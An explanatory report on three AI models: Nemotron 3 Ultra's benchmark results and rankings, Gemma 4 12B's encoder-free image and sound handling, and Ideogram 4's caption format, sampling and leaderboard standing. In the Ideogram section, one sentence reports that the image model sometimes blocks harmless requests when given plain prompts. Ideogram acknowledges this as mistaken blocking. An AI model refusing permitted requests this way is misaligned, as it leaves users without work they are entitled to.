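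When a model declines to answer more often, it also gives fewer right answers, because some of its guesses would have been right. NVIDIA's compression experiments used an earlier checkpoint of Ultra that declined less often. In the 4-bit format, that checkpoint got about 30 questions right and 34 wrong per 100, while the finished model got 25 right and 18 wrong. The later training therefore avoided roughly three wrong answers for each right answer lost. This is only a rough estimate of the trade-off, because other parts of the training changed as well.

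Ultra's lead is uncertain. Artificial Analysis, which created the test, measured Ultra's non-hallucination rate at 71%, below the 74.4% that NVIDIA measured for MiniMax 2.7, though the two figures come from different test runs. Ultra is still far more likely to decline to answer than Qwen3.5 or either DeepSeek model.

### The two tests NVIDIA saved for last

Developers test a model many times during training and keep the versions that score best. This can inflate its scores on those tests even when no test question gets into the training data. To check for this, NVIDIA set aside two benchmarks, PinchBench and ProfBench, and ran them only after the model was finished.

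PinchBench measures how well a model directs OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks autonomously. Ultra scored 90.0%, behind DeepSeek V4 Flash (91.3%) and Kimi K2.6 (90.2%). In ProfBench, the model researches and writes up professional questions in finance, consulting, chemistry and physics, using web search. A judge marks the result against criteria that people in those fields wrote. Ultra scored 56.0%, level with Kimi and behind DeepSeek's V4 Pro (59.9%) and V4 Flash (57.0%).

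Ultra came third or joint third on both, which is better than its usual place on the other agent tests. If NVIDIA had tuned the model too closely to its development tests, Ultra should have placed lower on these two than on the others. NVIDIA doesn't name OpenClaw among the agent programs in its training, so the PinchBench result suggests that Ultra can work in unfamiliar software. The ProfBench score shows that Ultra's trouble with web search doesn't extend to every research task.

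The design can't rule out that the tests influenced Ultra's training less directly. NVIDIA researchers created ProfBench, and PinchBench was familiar too, since *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article about the earlier Nemotron 3 Super, gives that model's score as 85.6%. The company could have chosen training data with such tasks in mind without running the tests. PinchBench also barely separates good models, since five of the seven scored between 86.6% and 91.3%. The two tests are good evidence that Ultra's agent skills are real, but they don't show that it equals the best open models.

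### The 89.1 on MMLU

One widely shared score for Ultra is 89.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. The score is for the base model rather than the finished one, and hardly anyone will use Ultra the way NVIDIA tested it. NVIDIA showed the base model five solved examples with each question and recorded the answer to which it gave the highest probability.

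The score is also little help in ranking Ultra, because the four other base models in the comparison, all older, scored between 86.5% and 87.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, Ultra's base model had a much larger lead, scoring 79.1% against 69.2% for the base version of Kimi K2. But the finished Ultra scored 86.8%, slightly below the 88.1% of the finished Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi. Artificial Analysis had already dropped MMLU-Pro from its index in January, in favour of harder and more practical tests.

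### The olympiad results

NVIDIA also reports impressive scores in competition mathematics:

| Competition | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 35 of 42 | 83.3% |
| Putnam 2025 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 116 of 120 | 96.7% |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 41 of 42 | 97.6% |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 173 of 210 | 82.3% |

These results come from a long search rather than a single attempt at each problem. For each problem, Ultra began by writing 128 separate proofs. It then checked them for errors, rewrote the promising ones and repeated the process over several rounds. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, its score rose from 77 points to 173 over the rounds. Human experts graded the proofs, except those for the USA olympiad.

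Each attempt could use up to 512,000 tokens, so the first 128 attempts at a single problem could in principle use about 65 million, more than Ultra used for the whole Intelligence Index in November. Real attempts would usually be much shorter. The results show that the model can produce and recognise correct proofs of very hard problems given enough tries, but not how often an ordinary user would get one. NVIDIA gives no scores for other open models using the same search. The only comparison is with Aletheia, a mathematics system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached 91.9% on IMO-ProofBench.

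NVIDIA also reports that Ultra scored 570 out of 600 on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. That would have placed it between the second and third human contestants. In the same table, Kimi K2.6 scored 585 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 580, so by June such a score was no longer exceptional for an open model.

### Where it stood by November

Ultra's score of 48 soon became hard to compare with newer results, because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index on 16 June, twelve days after the weights came out. The new version had harder agent tests. It dropped IFBench, one of the tests on which Ultra did best, and replaced the telecoms customer service test, on which NVIDIA had measured Ultra at 92.9%.

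GLM-5.2, released that month, immediately ranked first among open models on the new version, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* also places Ultra below both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates how far open models lagged by finding when a closed model first reached each one's score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Although that lag was short, GLM-5.2 was still nine points behind the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

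The gap between Chinese and closed models narrowed over the summer. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, against 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet available, but Kimi K3's were.

Version 5.0 in October replaced most of the remaining tests with harder ones, and a small revision, 5.0.1, followed in November. Scores fell sharply for models in general, so Ultra's drop from 48 to 12 doesn't mean the model got worse. The table combines Artificial Analysis' November page for Ultra with the firm's ranking of open models that month, *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models").

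| Open-weight model | Developer | Total parameters | Index 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8T | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552B | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753B | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594B | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1T | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27B | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection, US | 501B | 18 |
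| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA, US | 120B | 14 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA, US | 550B | 12 |

The median for large open models was 23. The ranking lists the successors to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of those models, so their last direct comparison with Ultra is from June. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is almost exactly Ultra's size and scores nearly three times as high. Qwen3.8 27B, which has a twentieth of Ultra's parameters, and a smaller NVIDIA model also score higher than Ultra.

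Factual recall may account for about half of Ultra's 12 points. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. If Ultra repeated its June results on the updated version of that test, it would earn about 6 points there. The tests of agent work, coding and science, which together make up most of the index, would then contribute only about 6.

America's best open model is now Inkling 2 Small, rather than one from NVIDIA. Inkling 2 Small is within two points of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 but 15 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has almost five times as many parameters. Ultra trailed Kimi K2.6 by six points in June, but the two gaps aren't directly comparable because they come from different versions of the index. Another ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, suggests a wider Chinese lead. It uses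 the firm's Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability from many tests, and all eleven models it lists in November are Chinese.

Closed models remain ahead of nearly all of these open models. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, scored 36 in November, three times Ultra's score and higher than any open model in the table except Kimi K3.1 Pro.

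## How does Gemma 4 12B handle images and sound without encoders?

Gemma 4 12B cuts a picture into squares and a recording into 40-millisecond slices, turns each piece into a token with very little arithmetic, and leaves the interpretation to the language model. On most tests it comes close to Google's older 26B version, which has a separate encoder for pictures. But at the default image setting, the 12B model converts documents to text less accurately than a much smaller Gemma, and in an outside test it made about twice as many mistakes in transcribing speech.

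### The usual design

Gemma 4 12B converts each text token into a list of 3,840 numbers by looking it up in a table. There are far too many possible pictures for such a table, so most models use an encoder, already trained on images or sound, to produce lists that the language model can use.

The 26B and 31B Gemma 4 models accept images but not sound. Their image encoder has 550M parameters in 27 layers. It cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and compares them using attention, so its output for one patch also reflects the surrounding ones. It then merges each block of nine patches into one, and a small connecting layer converts the result to the language model's format. The two phone models, E2B and E4B, have an image encoder with 150M parameters and a sound encoder with 305M, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Google kept the weights of all these encoders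 fixed while it trained the language models.

### Following one image

Gemma 4 12B uses at most 280 tokens per image by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation, *Gemma4 Unified*. Users can also set the limit to 70, 140, 560 or 1,120 tokens.

1. The software shrinks the photo to fit the limit. Each token covers 48 × 48 pixels, so 280 tokens cover 645,120 pixels, and the photo becomes 912 × 672.
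2. It cuts the photo into 19 columns and 14 rows, which makes 266 patches. Each has 48 × 48 pixels with three colour values, or 6,912 numbers.
3. The model normalises these numbers, which means rescaling them to a standard range, and multiplies them by a matrix of 6,912 × 3,840 weights. This leaves 3,840 numbers.
4. It adds the patch's position, using one learned list for the column and another for the row.
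5. It normalises the result, and a second matrix converts it to the format of text tokens.

Leaving out a few repeated normalisations, the whole calculation is:

token = P · norm( W · norm(patch) + X[column] + Y[row] )

W is the large matrix, P is the second one, and X and Y are the position tables. Google describes this as a single matrix multiplication with 35M parameters. W has 26.5M parameters, and the two position tables, with 1,120 entries each, have 8.6M together. That makes 35.1M, so Google's count seems to leave out P, which would add about 15M. Leaving it out is reasonable, since P does the same job as the connecting layer in models with encoders.

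As Grootendorst points out in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*, none of these steps uses attention, so the model converts each patch separately. The patches first influence one another inside the language model, whose 48 layers process them together with the user's text. If the token limit were raised to 1,120, the same photo would keep 1,824 × 1,344 pixels and take up 1,064 tokens.

### Following one second of sound

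Digital sound is a list of measurements of the sound wave, and Gemma 4 12B takes in 16,000 of them per second. The software cuts each second into 25 slices of 640 measurements. The model normalises each slice and multiplies it by a matrix of 640 × 3,840 weights to make one token. This matrix of about 2.5M weights replaces an encoder of 305M weights. Sound needs no position tables because, like text, it arrives in order.

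Google DeepMind's model card for the whole family, *Gemma 4 31B*, limits sound to 30 seconds, or 750 tokens, and video to 60 seconds at one frame per second. Google went well past both limits in a demonstration for developers, giving the model 313 frames and the sound from about five minutes of a keynote speech. At 70 tokens per frame, the pictures would take up only about 22,000 of the model's 256K tokens of context. The model gave a plausible answer to a question about the video, but one example is little evidence of how reliable it is at that length.

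Gemma 4 12B accepts text, images, sound and video, but can only produce text. Mustar's post overstated its abilities by calling it "any-to-any". The phrase probably comes from Hugging Face's software, which uses "any-to-any" as the task name when a developer loads the model.

### Where the encoders' work went

The language model has learned to do much of what the encoders did. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave it 1,000 speech recordings, each several times with different accompanying text and pictures. In the first 12 of the 48 layers, the model's internal numbers for the sound hardly changed when the text and pictures did. The text and pictures began to affect those numbers only in later layers. Images showed the same pattern when the accompanying text changed.

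A second experiment tested whether the early layers need to combine the inputs. The team ran a question, a picture and a sound through those layers separately, then joined the three. The model answered about as well as usual when the team joined them at any point up to layer 12, but did no better than guessing when they were joined much later. The first quarter of the model therefore behaves much like a set of separate encoders.

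Most speech systems, including the encoder that Google removed, start by measuring how strong the sound is in each range of pitch. Gemma 4 12B seems to have learned to do this itself. It receives only the raw wave, but by its third layer its internal numbers closely match those measurements. Information about speech sounds peaks at layer 8 and information about words at layer 9, and the meaning of whole sentences builds up from layer 10.

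Harwath and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate how the first 12 layers process sound. Those layers have 2.73B parameters, but a 200M-parameter copy kept most of their performance on a set of speech tasks. So the sound processing inside the model may need about as much capacity as the 305M-parameter encoder it replaced. The researchers warn that a model trained without an encoder has to spend time relearning what a ready-made one could have supplied.

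### What Google gained

The language model can start on an image sooner because no other network has to finish first. The technical report gives no timings, but a rough count suggests that removing the encoder saves about 30% of the arithmetic, leaving aside attention. For a 280-token image, the 550M encoder would have to process 2,520 small patches, which takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications, while the language model needs about 3 trillion. The saving would be a much smaller share of the total if a user sent one picture with a long document.

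Leaving out the encoders saves a modest amount of memory, since a 550M-parameter image encoder and a 305M-parameter sound encoder would have made the model about 7% larger. A single network is also simpler to load and compress, and Google says that using several networks fragments memory.

Removing the encoders also simplifies fine-tuning. Developers who fine-tune a model with encoders usually leave the encoders unchanged and train only the language model. Susano Pinto and colleagues explain that a single round of training changes how Gemma 4 12B handles text, images and sound. A company that works with medical scans, for example, could adapt the model's early processing of images as well as its vocabulary.

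Some evidence suggests that this is worth having. Google's *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a report on a model that converts text, images and sound into lists of numbers for search, found that training the Gemma 4 image encoder along with the rest gave much better results than keeping it fixed. But this also shows that developers can train an encoder when they want to, so the advantage of the 12B design is mainly convenience. Google also still used encoders in that model, which came out four months after Gemma 4 12B.

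### Reading documents

The clearest drawback appears when the model has few tokens for an image with a lot of text. The table gives Google's own results at the highest and default token limits. InfographicVQA tests question answering about infographics, and higher scores are better. OmniDocBench measures errors in converting pages to text, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Image encoder | InfographicVQA, 1,120 tokens | InfographicVQA, 280 tokens | OmniDocBench, 1,120 tokens | OmniDocBench, 280 tokens |
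|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | 550M | 89.3 | 77.8 | 0.149 | 0.269 |
| 12B | None | 88.4 | 58.7 | 0.164 | 0.408 |
| E4B | 150M | 70.0 | 54.8 | 0.181 | 0.307 |

At 1,120 tokens per image, the 12B model is almost as good as the 26B one. At 280, its score on infographics drops 30 points, compared with 11.5 for the 26B model, and it makes more errors on documents than E4B, which has fewer than half as many effective parameters. Scores on tests of reasoning about images barely change. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, the 12B model falls from 69.1% to 67.7%.

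A likely reason is the amount of text each token has to represent. At 280 tokens for an A4 page in ordinary type, each token covers a square about 15 mm wide, with perhaps 20 letters in it. Gemma 4 12B converts each square into a token with one matrix before any layer processes it. The encoder in the 26B model starts with patches a third as wide and passes them through 27 layers before merging them. At 1,120 tokens, each square holds about five letters, and the 12B model's disadvantage nearly disappears.

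The default limit is 280 tokens per image. Anyone using Gemma 4 12B to read invoices or scanned pages should raise it, and Google recommends a higher limit for small text in its model card. The higher limit uses four times as many tokens per image, which offsets some of the time saved by removing the encoder.

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, found the same weakness with a different test. They measured how well each model predicted text about a document before and after shuffling the image's patches. The more shuffling worsened the predictions, the more the model had relied on the arrangement of the page, which includes reading its text. With about 260 tokens per image, the 26B model benefited more from the intact page than the 12B model did. The difference was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that the factor by which the correct layout raised the right token's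 probability was about 1.2 times as large for the 26B model. With other settings, the 12B model's results overlapped with those of recent models that have encoders.

The 12B and 26B models differ in more than their encoders, so these comparisons can't prove that the missing encoder is to blame. Two controlled studies make that explanation more likely. Ge and colleagues trained models that were identical except for the encoder. Giving the models the image raised their accuracy on numbers in documents from 62% to 90% with a ready-made encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without one. These models were tiny and had little training, and the gap between finished products is far smaller.

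*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, by Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) from Meta and New York University, compared models with and without vision encoders. The models had up to 6.4B parameters and were trained from scratch on the same data with the same total computation. Those without encoders did about as well on text but worse on questions about images, especially those that involved charts or reading text in the image. Giving these models as many extra ordinary parameters as the encoder had did not close the gap. This contradicts earlier work by Shukor and colleagues, who found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder. Brown and colleagues suggest that the earlier study trained its encoder too slowly and judged the models by an average that hid differences in vision.

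The two studies disagree about why encoders help. Ge and colleagues attribute the benefit to pretraining, because an encoder that started with random weights didn't help. Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did just as well as a pretrained one, so they attribute the benefit to having weights dedicated to images. The second explanation seems more plausible for a model of Gemma's size. Ge's randomly initialized encoder trained on only 8 billion tokens, while Brown's shortest runs were equivalent to 56 billion and the longest to more than a trillion.

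Brown and colleagues also found that image-only weights inside the first layers of the language model worked about as well as a separate encoder. Google could perhaps use such weights to recover much of what it lost by dropping the encoder, and still have a single network.

### Transcribing speech

By Google's own figures, the 12B model handles sound better than the phone models. On FLEURS, a test of transcription in many languages, its error rate is 6.9%, against 8% for E4B. On CoVoST, which tests translation of speech into English, it scores 38.5 points and E4B scores 35.5, according to the model card.

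But Google left Chinese out of the 12B model's averages, and Chinese is the language from which E4B translates worst. In the technical report's scores for the six languages that both models have in common, the 12B model averages 41.5, only slightly more than E4B's 41.0, although its language model is more than twice the size.

In June, an outside developer named Ding tested the Gemma 4 models on GigaSpeech, a large collection of English recordings from sources such as podcasts and YouTube. Harwath and colleagues report that the 12B model got 23.9% of the words wrong, compared with 11.8% for E2B and 11.1% for E4B. FLEURS consists of people reading sentences aloud, so the 12B model may handle clear speech well but ordinary recordings badly. Ding tested the model in its first month, and faults in new software could have contributed to the errors. But Harwath and colleagues also found that its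 early layers were worse than dedicated speech encoders at recognising individual sounds and words, though competitive at identifying the speaker or the emotion. The smaller Gemma models seem safer for plain transcription.

Combining sound and images is harder still. Harwath and colleagues measured Gemma 4 12B at 40.4% on OmniBench, where each question requires both an image and a recording, and guessing would score 25%. Inkling-Small, a larger open model that also has no encoders, scored 43.8%.

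### Does it come close to the 26B model?

Google claimed at launch that the 12B model's benchmark performance was "nearing" that of the 26B one. These are Google's scores, in per cent, with the models reasoning before they answer:

| Test | E4B | 12B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 69.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.6 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 |
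| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 33.1 | 53.0 | 64.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 52.6 | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| IFBench | 44.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Customer service, average of three tests | 42.2 | 69.0 | 68.2 |
| MRCR (finding details in long texts) | 25.4 | 43.4 | 44.1 |

The claim is mostly fair. The 12B model matches the 26B model at following instructions, customer service and long texts, and scores within about five points of it on coding, science and questions with images. It is further behind in mathematics and on reasoning puzzles. Mustar's post correctly quoted the 12B model's AIME score of 77.5%, which is far above E4B's but 11 points below the 26B model's, one of the largest gaps between the two. That gap is about three problems out of 30.

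Independent results support Google's claim. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 12B (Reasoning)*, which reports Artificial Analysis' measurements, gives the model 29.2 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use at launch. Design for Online lists 31.2 for the 26B model. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 19 for E4B in April, so the 12B model is much closer to the 26B model than to E4B. On GPQA, the 12B model scored 75.3% and the 26B model scored 79.2%, almost the same gap as in Google's tests.

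The two sets of results conflict on customer service. In Google's technical report, the 12B model scores 54.4% on the telecoms test and the 26B model scores 43.0%. In Artificial Analysis' figures, which appear to come from the same test, the 12B model scores 36.3% and the 26B model 43.6%. Design for Online called its page for the 12B model preliminary, but the disagreement is large enough that neither model has a clear lead in this kind of work.

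The scores also depend heavily on whether the model reasons before answering. On a later, harder version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Gemma 4 12B* lists Gemma at 22 with reasoning and 13 without. A user who turns reasoning off for faster answers on a laptop should expect much weaker results than those in Google's table.

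## How does Ideogram 4 make images, and was it the best open image model?

Ideogram 4.0 turns random numbers into a picture in up to 48 steps, following a long caption that lists what the image should contain and where. At launch it was probably the best image model that anyone could download. Voters on two ranking sites clearly preferred it to other open models, though its lead on a third site was tiny. Some accounts wrongly called it the second-best image model overall. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 has since overtaken it.

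### A poster written as JSON

Ideogram (2026) trained the model only on captions in JSON, a format that programmers use for labelled pieces of information. A caption for a concert poster could look like this:

```json
{
  "high_level_description": "A poster for an evening jazz concert.",
  "style_description": {
    "aesthetics": "bold, nostalgic, uncluttered",
    "lighting": "flat, without shadows",
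    "medium": "graphic_design",
    "art_style": "screen print with simple shapes",
    "color_palette": ["#14213D", "#FCA311", "#F5F0E6"]
  },
  "compositional_deconstruction": {
    "background": "A dark blue harbour under a cream moon.",
    "elements": [
      {"type": "text", "bbox": [80, 100, 260, 900],
       "text": "HARBOUR JAZZ",
       "desc": "Wide cream capitals across the top."},
      {"type": "obj", "bbox": [350, 250, 900, 750],
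       "desc": "An orange saxophone standing upright."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The four numbers after "bbox" are the top, left, bottom and right edges of a bounding box. Ideogram's *Prompting Guide* explains that they run from 0 to 1,000 from the top left corner, whatever the picture's size. On a poster 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 tall, the headline's box extends from 123 to 399 pixels below the top edge and from 102 to 922 pixels from the left edge.

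The three colour codes stand for dark blue, orange and cream. A caption can list up to 16 colours for the whole picture and up to five more for each element. The list influences which colours dominate but doesn't exclude others, so a designer with strict brand colours still has to check the result.

The model receives the coordinates and colour codes as ordinary text and has learned from its training images what they usually mean, but nothing in the program forces the headline into its box.

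### Why Ideogram trained only on such captions

Ideogram wanted its model to learn as much as possible from each image, so its training captions describe nearly everything in the picture. With a short caption such as "a racing driver at a track", a model has to work out which parts of the photograph the words refer to, and it gets no information about the rest. One example in the guide, for a press photograph of a racing driver, lists 14 separate pieces of lettering, including the sponsors' names on the driver's uniform and the photo agency's watermark. Ideogram also wanted prompts to reach the model in the same format as the training captions.

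However, the model does worse with plain prompts, which are unlike anything in its training. They give users less control over layout and style, and the model is more likely to leave out an object or block a harmless request. Ideogram acknowledges the mistaken blocking and may fix it in a later checkpoint.

Few people want to write JSON by hand, so the software normally has a language model expand a plain prompt into a full caption. When the prompt is short, the language model makes many of the artistic choices. In omkamal's *Ideogram 4*, a developer's hands-on review, eleven words about a cat in a wizard hat became a caption of about 3,000 characters. The caption included a crystal ball and an invented chapter heading for the cat's spellbook, and both appeared in the picture.

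By default, Ideogram's servers do this rewriting. The company promised in its press release that customers could keep every request on their own hardware, but they can do so only if they change this setting. They can write the JSON themselves or rewrite prompts locally with the language model built into Ideogram 4.0, although Ideogram warns that the local method lowers quality. Ideogram's own website uses another rewriter, so it may produce a different picture from the same prompt.

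### From caption to tokens

The finished caption goes to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Qwen can also read images, but here it receives only text and doesn't write a reply. Each of its layers represents every token of the caption as a list of 4,096 numbers, and Ideogram 4.0 collects the lists from 13 layers spread through the network. Joined together, these lists contain 13 × 4,096 = 53,248 numbers per token, the size given in *max.pipelines.architectures.ideogram4*, a technical description of the model by the software company Modular.

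Numbers from the early layers mostly reflect individual words, while those from the later layers reflect what the words mean together. Both should help with a poster, because the model has to copy the headline exactly and also use the meaning of the word "headline".

The picture is also made of tokens. Each token represents a square of 16 × 16 pixels, with its 768 colour values compressed into 128 numbers. The poster has 64 × 96 = 6,144 tokens. The model passes the text and image tokens as one sequence through a diffusion transformer with 34 layers and 9.3B parameters. Ideogram calls this design "single-stream" because text and image have no separate branches. The words "HARBOUR JAZZ" and the squares where they belong can therefore influence one another in every layer.

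Finally, a decoder turns the 128 numbers in each image token back into pixels. Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4*, the documentation for running the model, lists a decoder of the type used in FLUX.2, an earlier image model from Black Forest Labs. Ideogram says it trained 4.0 "entirely from scratch". This is true of the diffusion transformer but not of Qwen, and it may not be true of the decoder.

### From noise to a picture

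Before the first step, the poster's 6,144 image tokens contain only random numbers, or noise. The model learns to turn noise into images by a method called flow matching. During training, the program takes a real image in its compressed form, generates noise of the same size, and mixes the two:

mixture = (1 − t) · noise + t · image

Here t is a number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the finished image). The model receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption. It has to predict the velocity, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the image. In the standard version of the method, training minimizes this error, averaged over many images, noise samples and values of t:

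error = ‖ v(mixture, t, caption) − (image − noise) ‖²

The model's prediction is v, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers. Suppose one number is −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the image. At t = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the model predicts 1.0, this number adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the velocity, moves every number a short way in that direction, and repeats. If the predictions were perfect, one step would be enough. But at the start, many different posters would fit the caption, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is their average, which would look blurry. After a few steps, the rough layout is in place, so fewer pictures are possible and the predictions become more specific.

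According to a University of Virginia guide (2026), flow matching is a mathematically cleaner variant of diffusion that needs fewer steps because the model learns straight paths from noise to image. Ideogram offers settings with 12, 20 and 48 steps.

### Two predictions at every step

Image models often follow their captions too loosely. Classifier-free guidance corrects this by exaggerating the caption's effect. At each step the program predicts the velocity once with the caption (v₊) and once without it (v₋), then combines the two:

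v = g · v₊ + (1 − g) · v₋

The guidance scale g sets the amount of exaggeration. If v₊ is 1.2, v₋ is 1.0 and g is 7, the result is 7 × 1.2 − 6 × 1.0 = 2.4. The caption raised the prediction by 0.2, and guidance made that difference seven times as large. At the highest quality setting, the program uses a scale of 7 for the first 45 steps and a scale of 3 for the last three. omkamal describes those last steps as gentle passes that clean up flaws.

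Each picture at this setting therefore takes 96 passes through a large network. Most systems use one network for both predictions and leave the caption blank for the second. Ideogram 4.0 has a separate network for each, so its engineers can refine them independently. The network without the caption processes only image tokens, so its passes take somewhat less computation.

The advertised 9.3B parameters seem to cover only one of these two networks. omkamal ran the 4-bit version, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card, and found that the whole system used about 16 GB, including 5.5 GB for Qwen. The remaining 10.5 GB roughly matches two networks of 9.3B parameters at half a byte per parameter, plus some overhead. With Qwen's 8B, the full system would have nearly 27B parameters. Ideogram stresses that its model renders text better than Qwen-Image (20B) and FLUX.2 dev (32B). The size difference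 is less impressive when the other parts are counted, though the rivals' figures may also leave out their text encoders.

Much of this work is unnecessary. If g is 1, the prediction without the caption drops out of the formula. The company fal, which hosts image models, used this in a version called Instant. It takes eight steps and needs no second network, so it makes eight passes instead of 96. The autumn edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which is based on blind votes, rates Instant at 983 and Ideogram's best setting at 1,011. By the usual Elo formula, voters would choose Instant about 46% of the time. Instant costs $7.50 per thousand images, compared with $100 for the original.

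### How well the boxes and lettering work

omkamal wrote captions for 14 pictures, from oil paintings to software diagrams, and ran them at 20 steps. The layout was excellent. In the diagrams and other pictures that depended on boxes, nothing was out of place. Large English lettering was also reliable, but small labels often went wrong. "SCAN" became "SCAH", and the name of Google's Pub/Sub service became "Pub/Suk". The model also garbled the numbers inside a chart.

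The Arabic text was much worse. The model added letters to the titles, and most of the smaller text was unreadable. This weakens Ideogram's claim to "best-in-class multilingual text rendering", at least for Arabic. However, one person judged only one attempt per caption, and 48 steps might have produced cleaner small text.

Ideogram's own benchmark results look better. In *Ideogram Scales Open Image Model with AMD Instinct™ GPU-Powered Inference*, a July article for the chipmaker AMD, Norouzi, Mu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.97 on X-Omni, a test of English lettering. Norouzi is Ideogram's chief executive, and AMD supplies some of the company's hardware. A score that high doesn't rule out the errors omkamal reported, which were mostly in very small text and in digits.

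For layout, Morphic cites Ideogram's score of 0.69 on the 7Bench benchmark. The score is the overlap between the box in the caption and the area the object fills, divided by the total area the two cover. An object of the right size would score 0.69 if it were about 18% of its width too far to one side. Ideogram reports that no closed model did as well. The boxes are therefore useful for composing a picture, but a designer who needs exact margins will have to adjust the result.

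### Rankings by outside voters

Ideogram called version 4.0 "the best open-weight image model by far". On Design Arena, a site that ranks models on design work, it had an Elo rating of 1,285 and led the next open model by 115 points, which means voters would prefer it over that model about two-thirds of the time. Its nearest open rivals were Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 and FLUX.2 dev.

The lead was smaller for general use. Arena (2026), the site formerly called LMArena, ranked Ideogram 4.0 ninth out of 66 models on launch day, with a rating of 1,204. The next-best open model, from Tencent, had 1,151, so voters would choose Ideogram's picture over Tencent's about 58% of the time.

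Arena's ratings also contradict Ideogram's claim in the press release that it had closed the quality gap between open and closed models. The top closed model, from OpenAI, was rated 1,384, which was 233 points above the best earlier open model and 180 above Ideogram 4.0, so Ideogram had closed less than a quarter of the gap. Its claim to be one of the top five image labs on Arena was out of date too, because OpenAI, Reve, Google, Microsoft and xAI all had higher-rated models. Reve's model had few votes and was probably new, so the claim may have been true shortly before.

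Artificial Analysis gave Ideogram the smallest lead. In June, its *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, the robot world model on Mustar's list, as the best open image model. The leaderboard had only just added Ideogram 4.0 and probably did not yet count it among the open models. By the autumn, with about 12,000 comparisons, Ideogram's best setting was 18 points ahead of NVIDIA's model and 11 ahead of FLUX.2 dev, which dated from November 2025. An 11-point lead means voters would choose Ideogram over FLUX.2 dev only about 52% of the time. At its default setting, Ideogram was three points ahead, which is within the margin of error.

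All three sites put Ideogram 4.0 ahead of earlier open models, but "by far" is only fair for design work. The difference between the sites is plausible because Ideogram built the model for posters, logos and layouts, and general prompts test these strengths less.

Someone who downloads the model may not get the quality that voters saw. traeai's *什么是 Ideogram-4.0 Quality* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Arena, lists the ranked version as "Ideogram-4.0 Quality". Quality is also the most expensive tier of Ideogram's hosted service, so Arena probably tested that service, which uses a different prompt rewriter. The public weights were also available only in compressed 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Both differences may be small, but they could make the downloaded model look worse.

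### The designers' tests and the claim to second place

ContraLabs, part of the freelance platform Contra, had ten professional designers compare the lettering of four models without knowing which was which. They picked Ideogram 4.0 as the best 47.9% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image 30.0%, FLUX.2 max 15.5% and xAI's Grok Imagine 15.0%. These figures add up to 108%, so the designers could probably name joint winners. The designers also rated whether they would use the pictures in client work, giving Ideogram an average of 3.55 out of 5 and Google's model 2.84.

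This is good evidence that Ideogram 4.0 could match or beat some closed models at lettering. But it doesn't help decide which open model was best, because all three rivals were closed. The comparison also left out OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which led Ideogram's own ranking.

Ideogram had graphic designers compare pictures blind for that ranking, with a focus on graphic design and photography. Ideogram 4.0 came second to GPT Image 2 at its medium setting. Blinding was a sensible precaution, but Ideogram chose the subjects and judges for a ranking of its own model. In July, Norouzi and colleagues restated the second-place result and attributed Ideogram's published results to an external third party, although Ideogram's own description of the model calls this benchmark internal.

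Others attributed the second place to Design Arena. Build Fast with AI, a tutorial site, said Ideogram ranked second overall there and that only closed models from OpenAI and Google scored higher. If both companies had a higher-scoring model, Ideogram's was third at best.

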